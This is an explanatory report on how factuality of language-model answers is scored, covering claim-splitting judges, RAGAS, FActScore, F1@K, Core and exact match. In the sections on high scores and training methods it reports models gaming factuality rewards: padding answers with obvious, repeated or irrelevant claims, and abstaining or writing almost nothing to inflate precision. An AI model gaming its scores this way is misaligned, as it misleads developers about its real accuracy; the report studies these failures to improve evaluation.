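Splitting an answer into claims may no longer improve the verdict if current models can read the whole answer carefully. Huang tested seven fact-checking programs with and without splitting, on short texts with a source document. Huang's splitter lowered the accuracy of all seven, and the best one fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Splits by GPT-4 helped three programs, hurt three and made no difference to one. Liu and colleagues also found that judging short claims directly, without splitting them, scored higher than every splitting method. The difference in F1 was small with one large model (86.2 to TriQua's 85.9) and larger with a smaller model (87.6 to 83.5).

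Both tests required every claim to pass before the text counted as supported, so small errors add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, a correct text with ten claims fails about 18% of the time, while an average like FActScore would drop by only 2 points. These results are therefore a stronger argument against using split claims for a single yes-or-no verdict than against scores that report the share of claims supported.

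Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two approaches more directly. Four judge models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, labelled answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference answer. One prompt told the judge to split the answer into claims, and another told it to judge the whole answer against a list of criteria. A third, which Zhang ran with three of the judges, split the reference answer and checked whether the candidate covered each part. These were GPT-4.1's accuracies:

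| Dataset | Split the answer | Judge the whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| ASQA (questions with several answers) | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI (answers that are lists) | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The results depend on whether the labels penalise incomplete answers. For ASQA and QAMPARI, Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping half of the correct ones and labelled them partially supported. A judge that splits such an answer into claims finds every claim correct and tends to accept it. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers. Splitting the reference worked much better because it gave the judge a list of what could be missing. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard that mostly accepted correct but incomplete ones, every judge tested did better by splitting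 the answer than by judging it whole, though only by one or two answers.

TruthfulQA is the closest match to RAGAS faithfulness and FActScore, because its wrong answers contradict the reference and neither metric is meant to measure completeness. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer into claims beat judging it whole by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. Zhang's judges split and checked the answer in a single call, whereas RAGAS and FActScore separate the two steps. For short answers, then, splitting adds little accuracy, and its main benefit is showing which claim failed. None of these comparisons used biographies with 35 claims, where a whole-answer judge would have to compress 35 findings into one label.

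## How far can the judging model's verdicts be trusted?

A claim-based score is an average of yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model. Before relying on those verdicts, a developer needs to know whether people reading the same passages, or another judge model, would reach the same ones. The judge's rule also has to suit the task, because a judge can apply an unsuitable rule without error. Min and colleagues' tests of the FActScore estimator showed that a judge can get the average right while misjudging many claims. The evidence below is about faithfulness.

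### Agreement with people

WikiEval only tested whether RAGAS picked the same answer as people. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports a correlation of 0.83 between RAGAS and human scores, which is also favourable but does not show whether the judge and the annotators rejected the same claims.

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judging model's verdicts with those of two annotators, claim by claim. The team rebuilt RAGAS in the statistical programming language R and used GPT-4o mini both to write the answers and to judge them. The system answered 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The annotators independently checked the same claims against the same retrieved passages.

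| Document | Claims | Agreement, judge with annotators | Agreement, annotator with annotator | Kappa, judge with annotators | Kappa, annotator with annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 90.1% | 95.4% | 0.257 | 0.604 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 93.1% | 95.4% | −0.010 | 0.615 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 90.3% | 96.1% | 0.303 | 0.749 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with the annotators as very strong. The percentages seem to bear this out, but the kappas are close to what chance would produce. The two measures differ so much because nearly all the claims were supported. If 95 of 100 claims are supported, a judge that accepts everything without reading it will agree with a perfect annotator 95% of the time and catch none of the errors. Kappa corrects for this:

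κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave out their usual number of acceptances and rejections at random.

The agreement figures that Rehman and colleagues report are detailed enough to work out how many claims each rater marked as unsupported:

| Document | Stricter annotator | Other annotator | Judge | Judge's rejections shared with the stricter / other annotator |
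|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 11 | 5 | 11 | 4 / 2 |
| Policy brief | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| *Alice* | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 / 2 |

For the policy brief, the judge rejected one of 175 claims, and neither annotator had rejected it. It accepted all 15 claims that the stricter annotator rejected. The judge and that annotator still gave the same verdict on 159 claims, or 90.9%, because both accepted almost everything. The agreement expected by chance is (160/175 × 174/175) + (15/175 × 1/175), or 91.0%, so their kappa is just below zero.

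A program that accepted every claim would have agreed with the annotators 93.9% of the time on the anatomy textbook, 93.7% on the policy brief and 91.6% on *Alice*, in each case more often than the judge did.

Rehman and colleagues point out that kappa can be close to zero even when two raters disagree on very few items. They therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one label dominates, and the judge scored between 0.885 and 0.926 on it. But the program that accepts everything would score about 0.93 on the anatomy claims, where the judge scored 0.885, so AC1 does not show that the judge can find errors either. The lopsided labels also don't fully explain the low kappas, since the two annotators faced the same imbalance and still reached a kappa of at least 0.6.

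The judge and the annotators agreed more closely on average scores than on individual verdicts. The judge's average was 0.833 for the anatomy answers, compared with 0.917 from the annotators. The averages were 0.983 and 0.952 for the policy answers, and 0.889 and 0.906 for the *Alice* answers. They disagreed about which set was worst, with the judge ranking the anatomy answers last and the annotators ranking *Alice* last. For individual anatomy answers, the judge's score differed from the annotators' by 0.155 on average.

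Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about RAGAS in general. The annotators checked claims that the judge had already extracted, so the comparison doesn't cover errors in splitting answers into claims. Every question was also answerable from its document, which left few unsupported claims to find. With only 5 to 15 rejections per annotator and document, the kappas are imprecise. At the rate of about 6% in the first two documents, a test would need roughly 800 claims to include 50 unsupported ones. Adding questions that the documents can't answer would take less work. Anyone who validates a judge should report what share of the unsupported claims it caught, since overall agreement is a poor measure of this.

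### Agreement with other judges

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used GPT-5.1 as its RAGAS judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescore 80 of the answers. The two judges' average scores were close, at 0.879 and 0.860, but only 66% of their scores for individual answers were within 0.1 of each other, and the rank correlation was 0.42. A third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 220 examples and agreed with GPT-5.1 about as well (a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35).

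The paper concludes that exact scores depend on the judge but that the ranking of its four main RAG configurations does not. This is plausible for configurations whose scores are far apart. On the smallest collection of documents, the four faithfulness scores were 0.52, 0.74, 0.91 and 0.92. A change of judge is unlikely to reverse the first two, but the last two differ by much less than the judges' scores for a typical answer do.

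Changing the judge can also change how many answers a developer has to review. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a faithfulness checker that splits an answer into claims and flags it if any claim fails. They ran the checker with GPT-4o mini and with GLM-4.7, a larger open model, on two sets of answers in which people had marked the errors.

| Test set | Model | Faulty answers that it flagged | Flagged answers that were faulty |
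|---|---|---|---|
| 408 answers | GPT-4o mini | 71.8% | 84.5% |
| 408 answers | GLM-4.7 | 98.3% | 80.8% |
| 2,675 answers | GPT-4o mini | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| 2,675 answers | GLM-4.7 | 99.2% | 66.3% |

These percentages imply that GLM-4.7 flagged 43% more answers than GPT-4o mini in the smaller set and 27% more in the larger one, although Yu and colleagues call the performance "broadly stable". Most of the extra flags were correct in the smaller set, but in the larger set most were false alarms, as were a third of all GLM-4.7's flags. Part of the change may come from splitting, because Yu and colleagues replaced the model for both steps.

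In one recent study, whether two models differed depended on the choice of judge. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested what models do when their reference material covers only part of a question. Mohammadi wrote five questions with three parts each. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. Mohammadi paired each question with six selections of material, covering anywhere from one part to all three, for a total of 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Llama 3.1 model each answered every case five times.

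Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part of each response, using Mohammadi's own rules rather than those of RAGAS. A part counted as correct if the model answered it from the material alone, or made no claim where the material gave no answer. Claude Haiku got 54% of the parts right and Llama 44%. The 95% confidence interval for this 10-point difference ran from 1 to 19 points, so the difference was barely statistically significant.

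Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same responses. It judged that Claude Haiku got 30% right and Llama 32%, so the earlier gap between them disappeared (−0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08). The new judge was much stricter about unsupported additions to parts that the material did cover. It found them in 56% of those parts for Claude Haiku, up from 25%, and in 41% for Llama, up from 26%. The larger increase for Claude Haiku suggests that the first judge may have favoured its own answers, but Mohammadi notes that the two models also write differently and that the data can't separate the two explanations. Both judges come from Anthropic, so a judge from another company might disagree even more.

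### When the context covers only part of the question

Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rates fell to 0% for Claude Haiku and 6% for Llama. Most developers of RAG systems want this behaviour, and a faithfulness metric should reward it.

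Mohammadi ran version 0.4.3 of the Ragas library, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, on 20 responses from an earlier round of the study. Mohammadi had labelled these responses by hand and found at least one unsupported claim in 15 of them. If a score below 1 counts as detecting an unsupported claim, the RAGAS scores matched the hand labels on 15 of the 20 responses.

RAGAS scored all 20 responses below 1, including the five clean ones. Flagging every response without reading it would also have matched 15 of the 20 hand labels. No threshold separated the clean responses from the others. Mohammadi's own judge, which had instructions written for this task, matched 19 of the labels.

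RAGAS marked the clean responses down because it counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the material, and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. This can put a bad answer ahead of a good one. Suppose the material for the student's question states that the degree qualifies and that the course requires a score of 6.5, but doesn't mention averages. These two answers are invented:

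| Answer | Supported claims | Claims not in the material | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your degree qualifies and you need 6.5. I don't have information about your average. Please ask the admissions office." | Degree, score | Missing information, advice | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| "Your degree qualifies, you need 6.5, and your average is high enough." | Degree, score | Average | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

The second answer scores higher even though it made up a fact that could lose the student a place. The treatment of refusals is also inconsistent. Users of an earlier version of the library got no score when an answer contained no claims, but in Mohammadi's test the judge treated a statement about missing information as a claim and rejected it.

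Mohammadi does not consider this a flaw in RAGAS, since the score measures whether a response stays within its context. This is a fair defence for advice, which the context usually doesn't contain, but it is less convincing for arithmetic. Es and colleagues' definition accepts anything that can be inferred from the context, including a correct sum of two figures given there, so a judge that rejects the sum is applying a stricter rule than the paper's.

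A developer could probably fix much of the problem by removing advice and statements about missing information before verification, much as VeriScore leaves out claims that can't be checked. The first answer would then score 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Mohammadi did not test this. The developer would also need to check separately that the information was missing, because otherwise a system could score well by wrongly claiming that its documents lacked it.

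The study is a small pilot. One person wrote the cases and the rules and did all the labelling, and the result for RAGAS depends on 20 responses and a single judge model. It shows that the problem occurs, but not how often it would occur in other systems.

### Supported, or only not contradicted

RAGAS and DeepEval's looser rule differ only on claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts. If s, c and u are the shares of claims that the context supports, contradicts and leaves unsettled, then

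score under the support rule = s

score under the non-contradiction rule = s + u = 1 − c

The example answer about the clock tower scored 0.6 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second because the context neither supported nor contradicted one of its five claims. The gap between the scores always equals u, the fraction of such claims, so it is largest when the context is least relevant to the answer.

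*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the biomedical test described earlier, shows the extreme case. With no retrieved passages, every claim is unsettled and u is 1, which is why DeepEval's faithfulness score reached 0.978. The answers were worse without retrieval, and their average relevance fell from at least 0.658 to 0.287.

The rules are easy to confuse, even within the paper. Its methods section defines faithfulness as whether the context supports every claim, but its discussion attributes the 0.978 to DeepEval looking for contradictions. This lenient rule may also help explain why the five retrieval methods scored almost the same on faithfulness, although the share of relevant material they retrieved varied a good deal. The paper credits the prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, and that explanation fits the data too.

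The same prompt required the model to end each answer with a note that it was not medical advice and that the user should consult a professional. This note passes under the non-contradiction rule, but under the support rule, a judge that behaved like the one in Mohammadi's test would mark it as unsupported in every answer. The non-contradiction rule therefore handles warnings, advice and admissions of ignorance better, but it also accepts any invented fact that the context does not cover.

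The support rule is therefore the better choice for private records if the developer handles advice and refusals separately, while the non-contradiction rule suits an assistant that is allowed to add general knowledge. With Yu and colleagues' checker, the developer doesn't have to choose in advance, because it labels each claim as entailed (supported), contradicted or baseless. The developer can calculate both scores from the same verdicts and see how much of the difference comes from claims the context doesn't settle.

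### When "many" becomes "all"

Some of the hardest claims to judge are stronger versions of claims in the source. After Mohammadi told the models to stay within the material, they rarely added new facts, and most of the remaining failures were of this kind. The material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered a question about using one with a flat "No". A model changed "Most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". The material gave consent and a contract as examples of a lawful basis for handling someone's data, but a model told the user that explicit consent was necessary.

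A claim that all programmes require 6.5 shares nearly all its words with a source that says most do, so a judge that looks for matching content will tend to accept it. But the source doesn't establish that any particular programme requires 6.5, and the student may be applying to one of the exceptions. The non-contradiction rule wouldn't catch this error even with a perfect judge, because "most programmes require 6.5" is compatible with all of them requiring it.

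In these cases, the measured rate of unsupported additions depends heavily on the judge. With the added instruction, Claude Haiku as judge found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet, judging the same answers, found them in 17% of Haiku's and 19% of Llama's. A developer who saw only Haiku's verdicts would have concluded that the instruction had almost solved the problem.

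People also find strengthened wording hard to judge. Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts each without seeing the judge's verdicts. The rules for the first sample had no separate verdict for a correct answer with an unsupported addition, and Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 parts. After Mohammadi introduced that verdict, they agreed on only 18. Five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes, three were additions the judge had clearly missed, and four were borderline.

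Mohammadi then wrote more detailed rules, which accept a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but not one that drops a qualifier. In the third sample, Mohammadi agreed with Claude Haiku in 20 of 30 cases and with Claude Sonnet in 22. Claude Haiku missed three strengthened answers, and Mohammadi wrongly objected to three close paraphrases.

Larger sets of human labels have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues rechecked RAGTruth, a widely used collection of RAG answers in which annotators had marked the unfaithful passages. They used a language model to find 1,546 answers where its labels differed from the original ones, and two of the researchers reviewed each answer. They marked 3,540 more passages as unfaithful, and 676 of the answers had no marked errors before the review. About 39% of the new passages generalised beyond the source, and another 18% presented an inference as a fact. For example,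 one article discussed whether a university fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and noted that the fraternity would have to establish damages. The answer stated that the fraternity could not demonstrate financial harm.

A judge that caught these errors would have scored lower against the original labels, so low agreement with people can sometimes mean that the people missed something. Yu and colleagues report that their own checker still has trouble with such cases and may treat a cautious statement in the source as equivalent to a confident version in the answer when the topic is the same. Until judges improve at this, it makes sense for developers to manually check a sample of accepted claims whose source contains words such as "most", "may" or "if".

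## What can a high score hide?

RAGAS faithfulness and FActScore both measure the share of a text's claims that are supported, so facts the text leaves out don't lower either score. A supported claim also counts in full even if it is irrelevant, obvious, or repeats an earlier one.

Min and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a short biography of Mary I of England. It covers her parents, the annulment of their marriage, her exclusion from the line of succession and the start of her reign in July 1553. The biography is accurate, so its factual precision is high, but its factual recall is low because it never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

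Min and colleagues recommend publishing two more figures with every FActScore: the share of prompts the model declined and the average number of claims per response. In their results, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, but GPT-4 declined 12% of the prompts and made 61 claims per biography, while ChatGPT declined 16% and made 37. Multiplying the share of prompts answered by the claims per biography and the score, with ChatGPT as judge, gives roughly 39 supported claims per prompt for GPT-4 and 22 for ChatGPT.

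FActScore's definition excludes declined prompts, so a model can raise its score by answering only the easiest ones. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested KnowRL, a method for training models to be more factual. Its developers calculate accuracy over attempted questions only. On 500 short questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

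### Setting a target number of facts

A common remedy is F1@K, which comes from SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE splits a text into claims, drops those it judges irrelevant and checks the rest with Google searches. F1@K combines factual precision with a simple form of recall. If a text makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

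precision = S ÷ N

recall@K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K)

A text with no supported claims scores 0. *FactReasoner* (2025) describes K as the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a number is used instead of a list because nobody can define every fact that an open-ended answer should contain.

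The choice of K can decide which of two texts scores higher. Suppose a cautious text makes 12 claims, all supported, and a longer one makes 30, of which 20 are supported:

| K | F1@K, cautious text | F1@K, longer text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues use F1@K for VeriScore, setting K for each type of prompt to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they are testing. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K from different groups of models. One group included five versions of a model that gives very short answers, which lowered K to 5. An ordinary Llama model's biographies scored 0.442 with that K and 0.331 with a K of 29. The order of the six models did not change, but F1@K scores from two papers are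 comparable only if both used the same K.

F1@K can also rise when a text becomes less accurate. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested several ways of training models to make fewer factual errors and reported precision and recall separately. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over five sets of prompts, in percent:

| Training | Precision | Recall@K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
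| None of these methods | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Training to abstain when unsure | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| Reward based on VeriScore | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The reward based on VeriScore raised F1@K by more than six points, almost entirely because the model made more supported claims. On the hardest prompts in the Factory test set, precision fell from 58.9 to 50.1 while F1@K rose from 54.2 to 61.0. Someone who saw only the combined score would have thought the model had become more reliable. Luo and colleagues' own method trains the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable steps. It improved both precision and recall for this model, and for the larger Qwen3 14B it raised precision by about ten points and lowered recall by one.

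Training the model to abstain lowered both its precision and its recall, probably because a refusal contains no supported claims and counts as zero in the average. FActScore's definition excludes refusals, so abstaining can raise a model's FActScore while sharply lowering its F1@K. Neither score distinguishes a justified refusal from an unhelpful one, and RAGAS can also give a justified refusal a lower score.

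### Checking for the facts that matter

F1@K counts facts regardless of which ones they are. A biography of Mary I could reach full recall by adding 20 true details about her palaces and still leave out how she became queen. FActScore's length penalty has the same limitation.

*Beyond Precision* compares the text with a list of facts that it ought to contain. The software retrieves documents about the prompt, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps to answer the prompt, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is to the topic. The fact's importance is

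importance = α × (r − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (s − 1) ÷ 4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. The judge also decides whether the text states or clearly implies each fact. The score is then

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all the facts

Here is how this might work for the biography of Mary I, with invented ratings and with α and β both set to 1:

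| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She became queen in 1553 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Her parents were Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Edward VI was her half-brother | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Parliament restored her to the line of succession | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | No |
| She took the throne from Lady Jane Grey | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | No |

The text covers three of the five facts, so its ordinary recall is 0.60. Its weighted recall is 4.5 ÷ 8, or 0.56, because the missing facts are more important than average.

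*Beyond Precision* tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three kinds of prompts. With all facts weighted equally, the lowest and highest scores were:

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact (questions on 38 topics) | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm (varied writing tasks) | 20–33% | 4–9% |

The paper concludes that models are much better at precision than at recall. This is clearly true on LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Longer answers were not a reliable fix for low recall. On LongFact, Gemini made about eight claims for every fact on the list and had the highest recall and the lowest precision of the six. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per fact and came within two points of Gemini's recall, with precision ten points higher.

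When the list was limited to the most important facts, the models covered a larger share of it. Separating important facts from minor ones is useful because omitting the main event is worse than omitting a small detail. But the list includes only facts from the retrieved documents, so if those do not explain how Mary became queen, leaving it out does not lower the biography's score. The paper also does not compare the judge's importance ratings with human ones.

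### Obvious and repeated facts

A text can raise its precision with padding even when recall is also measured. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human.

Sometimes the splitter adds the padding, as in the Harlow Bridge example. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare SAFE's claims with VeriScore's, and the annotators complained that SAFE's often overlapped or were trivial. In one case, SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

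Core, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, selects claims after the splitter has produced them and before the judge checks them. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. From "Adil Rami is a professional football player", "Adil Rami is part of a football squad" and "Adil Rami is a player in a football league", it should keep only one. It also limits the share of claims that do not follow from the original sentence. Among the selections that meet these conditions, the software chooses the one with the greatest total weight, where

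weight of a claim = −log P(claim, given a statement true of almost anyone)

For biographies, these general statements include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A separate model estimates how likely the claim is given each statement, and the software uses the highest estimate. With natural logarithms, a claim with a 90% probability has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a 1% probability has a weight of about 4.6. Core drops claims that follow directly from the general statements, and can also drop claims from irrelevant sentences.

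The weights also stop a text from gaining credit by listing every possibility. If a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails, checking the two halves separately gives a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim because it is less probable than the two halves together, so the score is 0.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. One was Mistral 7B and the other was GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. These were their FActScores:

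| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model must be able to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it.

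In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues planted errors in good biographies and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted versions scored higher than the originals under FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core can also lower the scores of ordinary text. Scores fell by less than six points for biographies but by twelve for medical answers, from 83.4 to 71.3. Jiang and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so their tests show that Core resists these two tricks, but not that its scores are more accurate in normal use.

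Adding words that contain no facts can raise some automatic scores. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six methods that score how well a summary matches its source. They added phrases such as "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. On average, four of the methods scored the longer versions 0.1 to 0.15 higher, about the same increase as when people corrected the summaries' errors. In one example, adding a sentence that said the summary matched the document raised a score from 0.33 to 0.76.

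All four methods used models trained specifically for such comparisons. Scores from GPT-4o mini, which was only instructed to rate the summary, barely changed. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test RAGAS or FActScore, but these metrics also usually rely on a general model given instructions, so empty phrases would probably have little effect on their scores. A developer who replaces the RAGAS judge with a small trained classifier, as the library allows, should check for this problem first.

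### Five training methods, tested again

These weaknesses matter more when developers use the scores to train models, because a model can learn to score higher without becoming more accurate. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods for training models to be more factual:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by the share of their claims that evidence supports.
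- FactAlign labels an answer as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, with further points for format and factual reasoning.
- FactGRPO gives a reward based mainly on S ÷ (1 + N), with a small bonus for relevance.
- FAITH bases its reward on whether the model seems to know the answer and whether its response reflects that.

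The team first repeated each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME improved biographies but made the model less helpful, which its developers had claimed it would not do. FactAlign's published model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from, but when the team trained its own version, the score fell by 2.6 points.

The team then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore. These are the averages for about 490 biographies:

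| Version | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because it wrote almost nothing. Its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, compared with 274 words for the original model. Its F1@20 was 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the original. On a second set of general factual prompts, most of its answers contained no claims. Its precision there was 10% if those answers counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

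Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the versions that wrote at length by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general prompts. FactGRPO had the highest precision on the general prompts before filtering, at 62.4%, but fell to 47.1% afterwards, level with KnowRL and below the other long-form versions.

Irrelevant claims can earn a reward, as one biography shows. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a model from an early FactGRPO run replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factual part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1, and the relevance part was 0.

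Amatya and colleagues describe adding true but irrelevant claims as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in how it is scored. The reward does rise with the number of such claims. But 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained them, the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for the long-form versions. There is therefore little evidence that the reward led the model to add them.

Repetition inflated the scores too. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two separate supported claims. For a singer, it accepted bare song titles as claims. The step that splits responses into claims was also unstable. Two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

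Only FAITH and FactGRPO scored significantly better than the original model on any measure, and FAITH's higher precision was misleading. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was only 0.017 higher than the original's, and that gain was no longer statistically significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

This is weak evidence that the training methods don't work, because the team used one small model, trained each version once and gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published training. The evidence about the scores is stronger, because changing the factuality measure often moved the results more than changing the training method did.

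The choice of evidence had a particularly large effect. In the switch from web search to Wikipedia described earlier, the original model's score fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, while FLAME and FactGRPO went from scoring just below it to scoring above it. *Beyond Precision* reports 8.0% for biographies by the same Llama model, with different prompts, evidence and judge. None of these figures is a good estimate of how much of the model's writing is true.

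The true share of supported claims is probably higher than the web-search figure. Two of the researchers did the 300-claim audit mentioned earlier without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed that 24 were not really claims. Where they agreed about support, they confirmed only 65% of VeriScore's rejections, compared with 97% of its acceptances. If these rates applied to the original model's biographies, the evidence would support about 57% of the claims (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35), not 35%. This correction is rough because it ignores the claims on which the researchers disagreed, and because they chose a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

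The relevance filter was also too strict. The researchers confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 7 and 11 to 15 points probably overstate how much irrelevant material had inflated the scores.

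## What does exact match measure, and where does it fail?

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is the same string as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. It needs no judge model and doesn't split the answer into claims. A system's score on a set of questions is the share of its answers that match.

Before comparing the two strings, the software usually converts them to lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The Beatles." and "beatles" match. If a question has several reference answers, matching any one of them is enough.

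Evaluators borrowed exact match from SQuAD, a 2016 reading comprehension test, according to *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). Each SQuAD answer is a phrase in a passage supplied with the question. A system that copies the right phrase matches the reference exactly, so comparing strings works well. Researchers then applied the measure to questions without a passage, such as those in NQ-open, which people had typed into Google. A system can word a correct answer to these questions in many ways, and the list of reference answers rarely covers them all.

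### Partial credit

Two looser measures also compare strings. Containment gives a score of 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the output. Word-overlap F1 ignores word order and gives credit for shared words:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the output

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is who designed the Harlow Bridge, the reference is "Ada Venn", and the system outputs "The bridge was designed by Ada Venn". Exact match gives 0 and containment gives 1. After normalisation the output has six words, two of them shared with the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Other outputs expose the weaknesses of each measure:

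| Output | Right? | Exact match | Containment | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Venn" | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The bridge was designed by Ada Venn" | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Venn" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "Ada Quill" | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Ada Venn did not design it" | No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Word-overlap F1 gives a correct sentence, a wrong name and a denial the same score of 0.5. Containment, which checks whether the reference answer appears in the output, correctly accepts the full sentence but also accepts the denial. It would also accept a list of ten possible designers if the right one were among them.

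### The 2023 study of exact-match failures

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how many correct answers exact match rejects. They took 301 questions from NQ-open and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled the 202 cases on which they disagreed. These are some of the results, in percent:

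| System | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no sample answers | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 sample answers | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR (copies phrases from Wikipedia) | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
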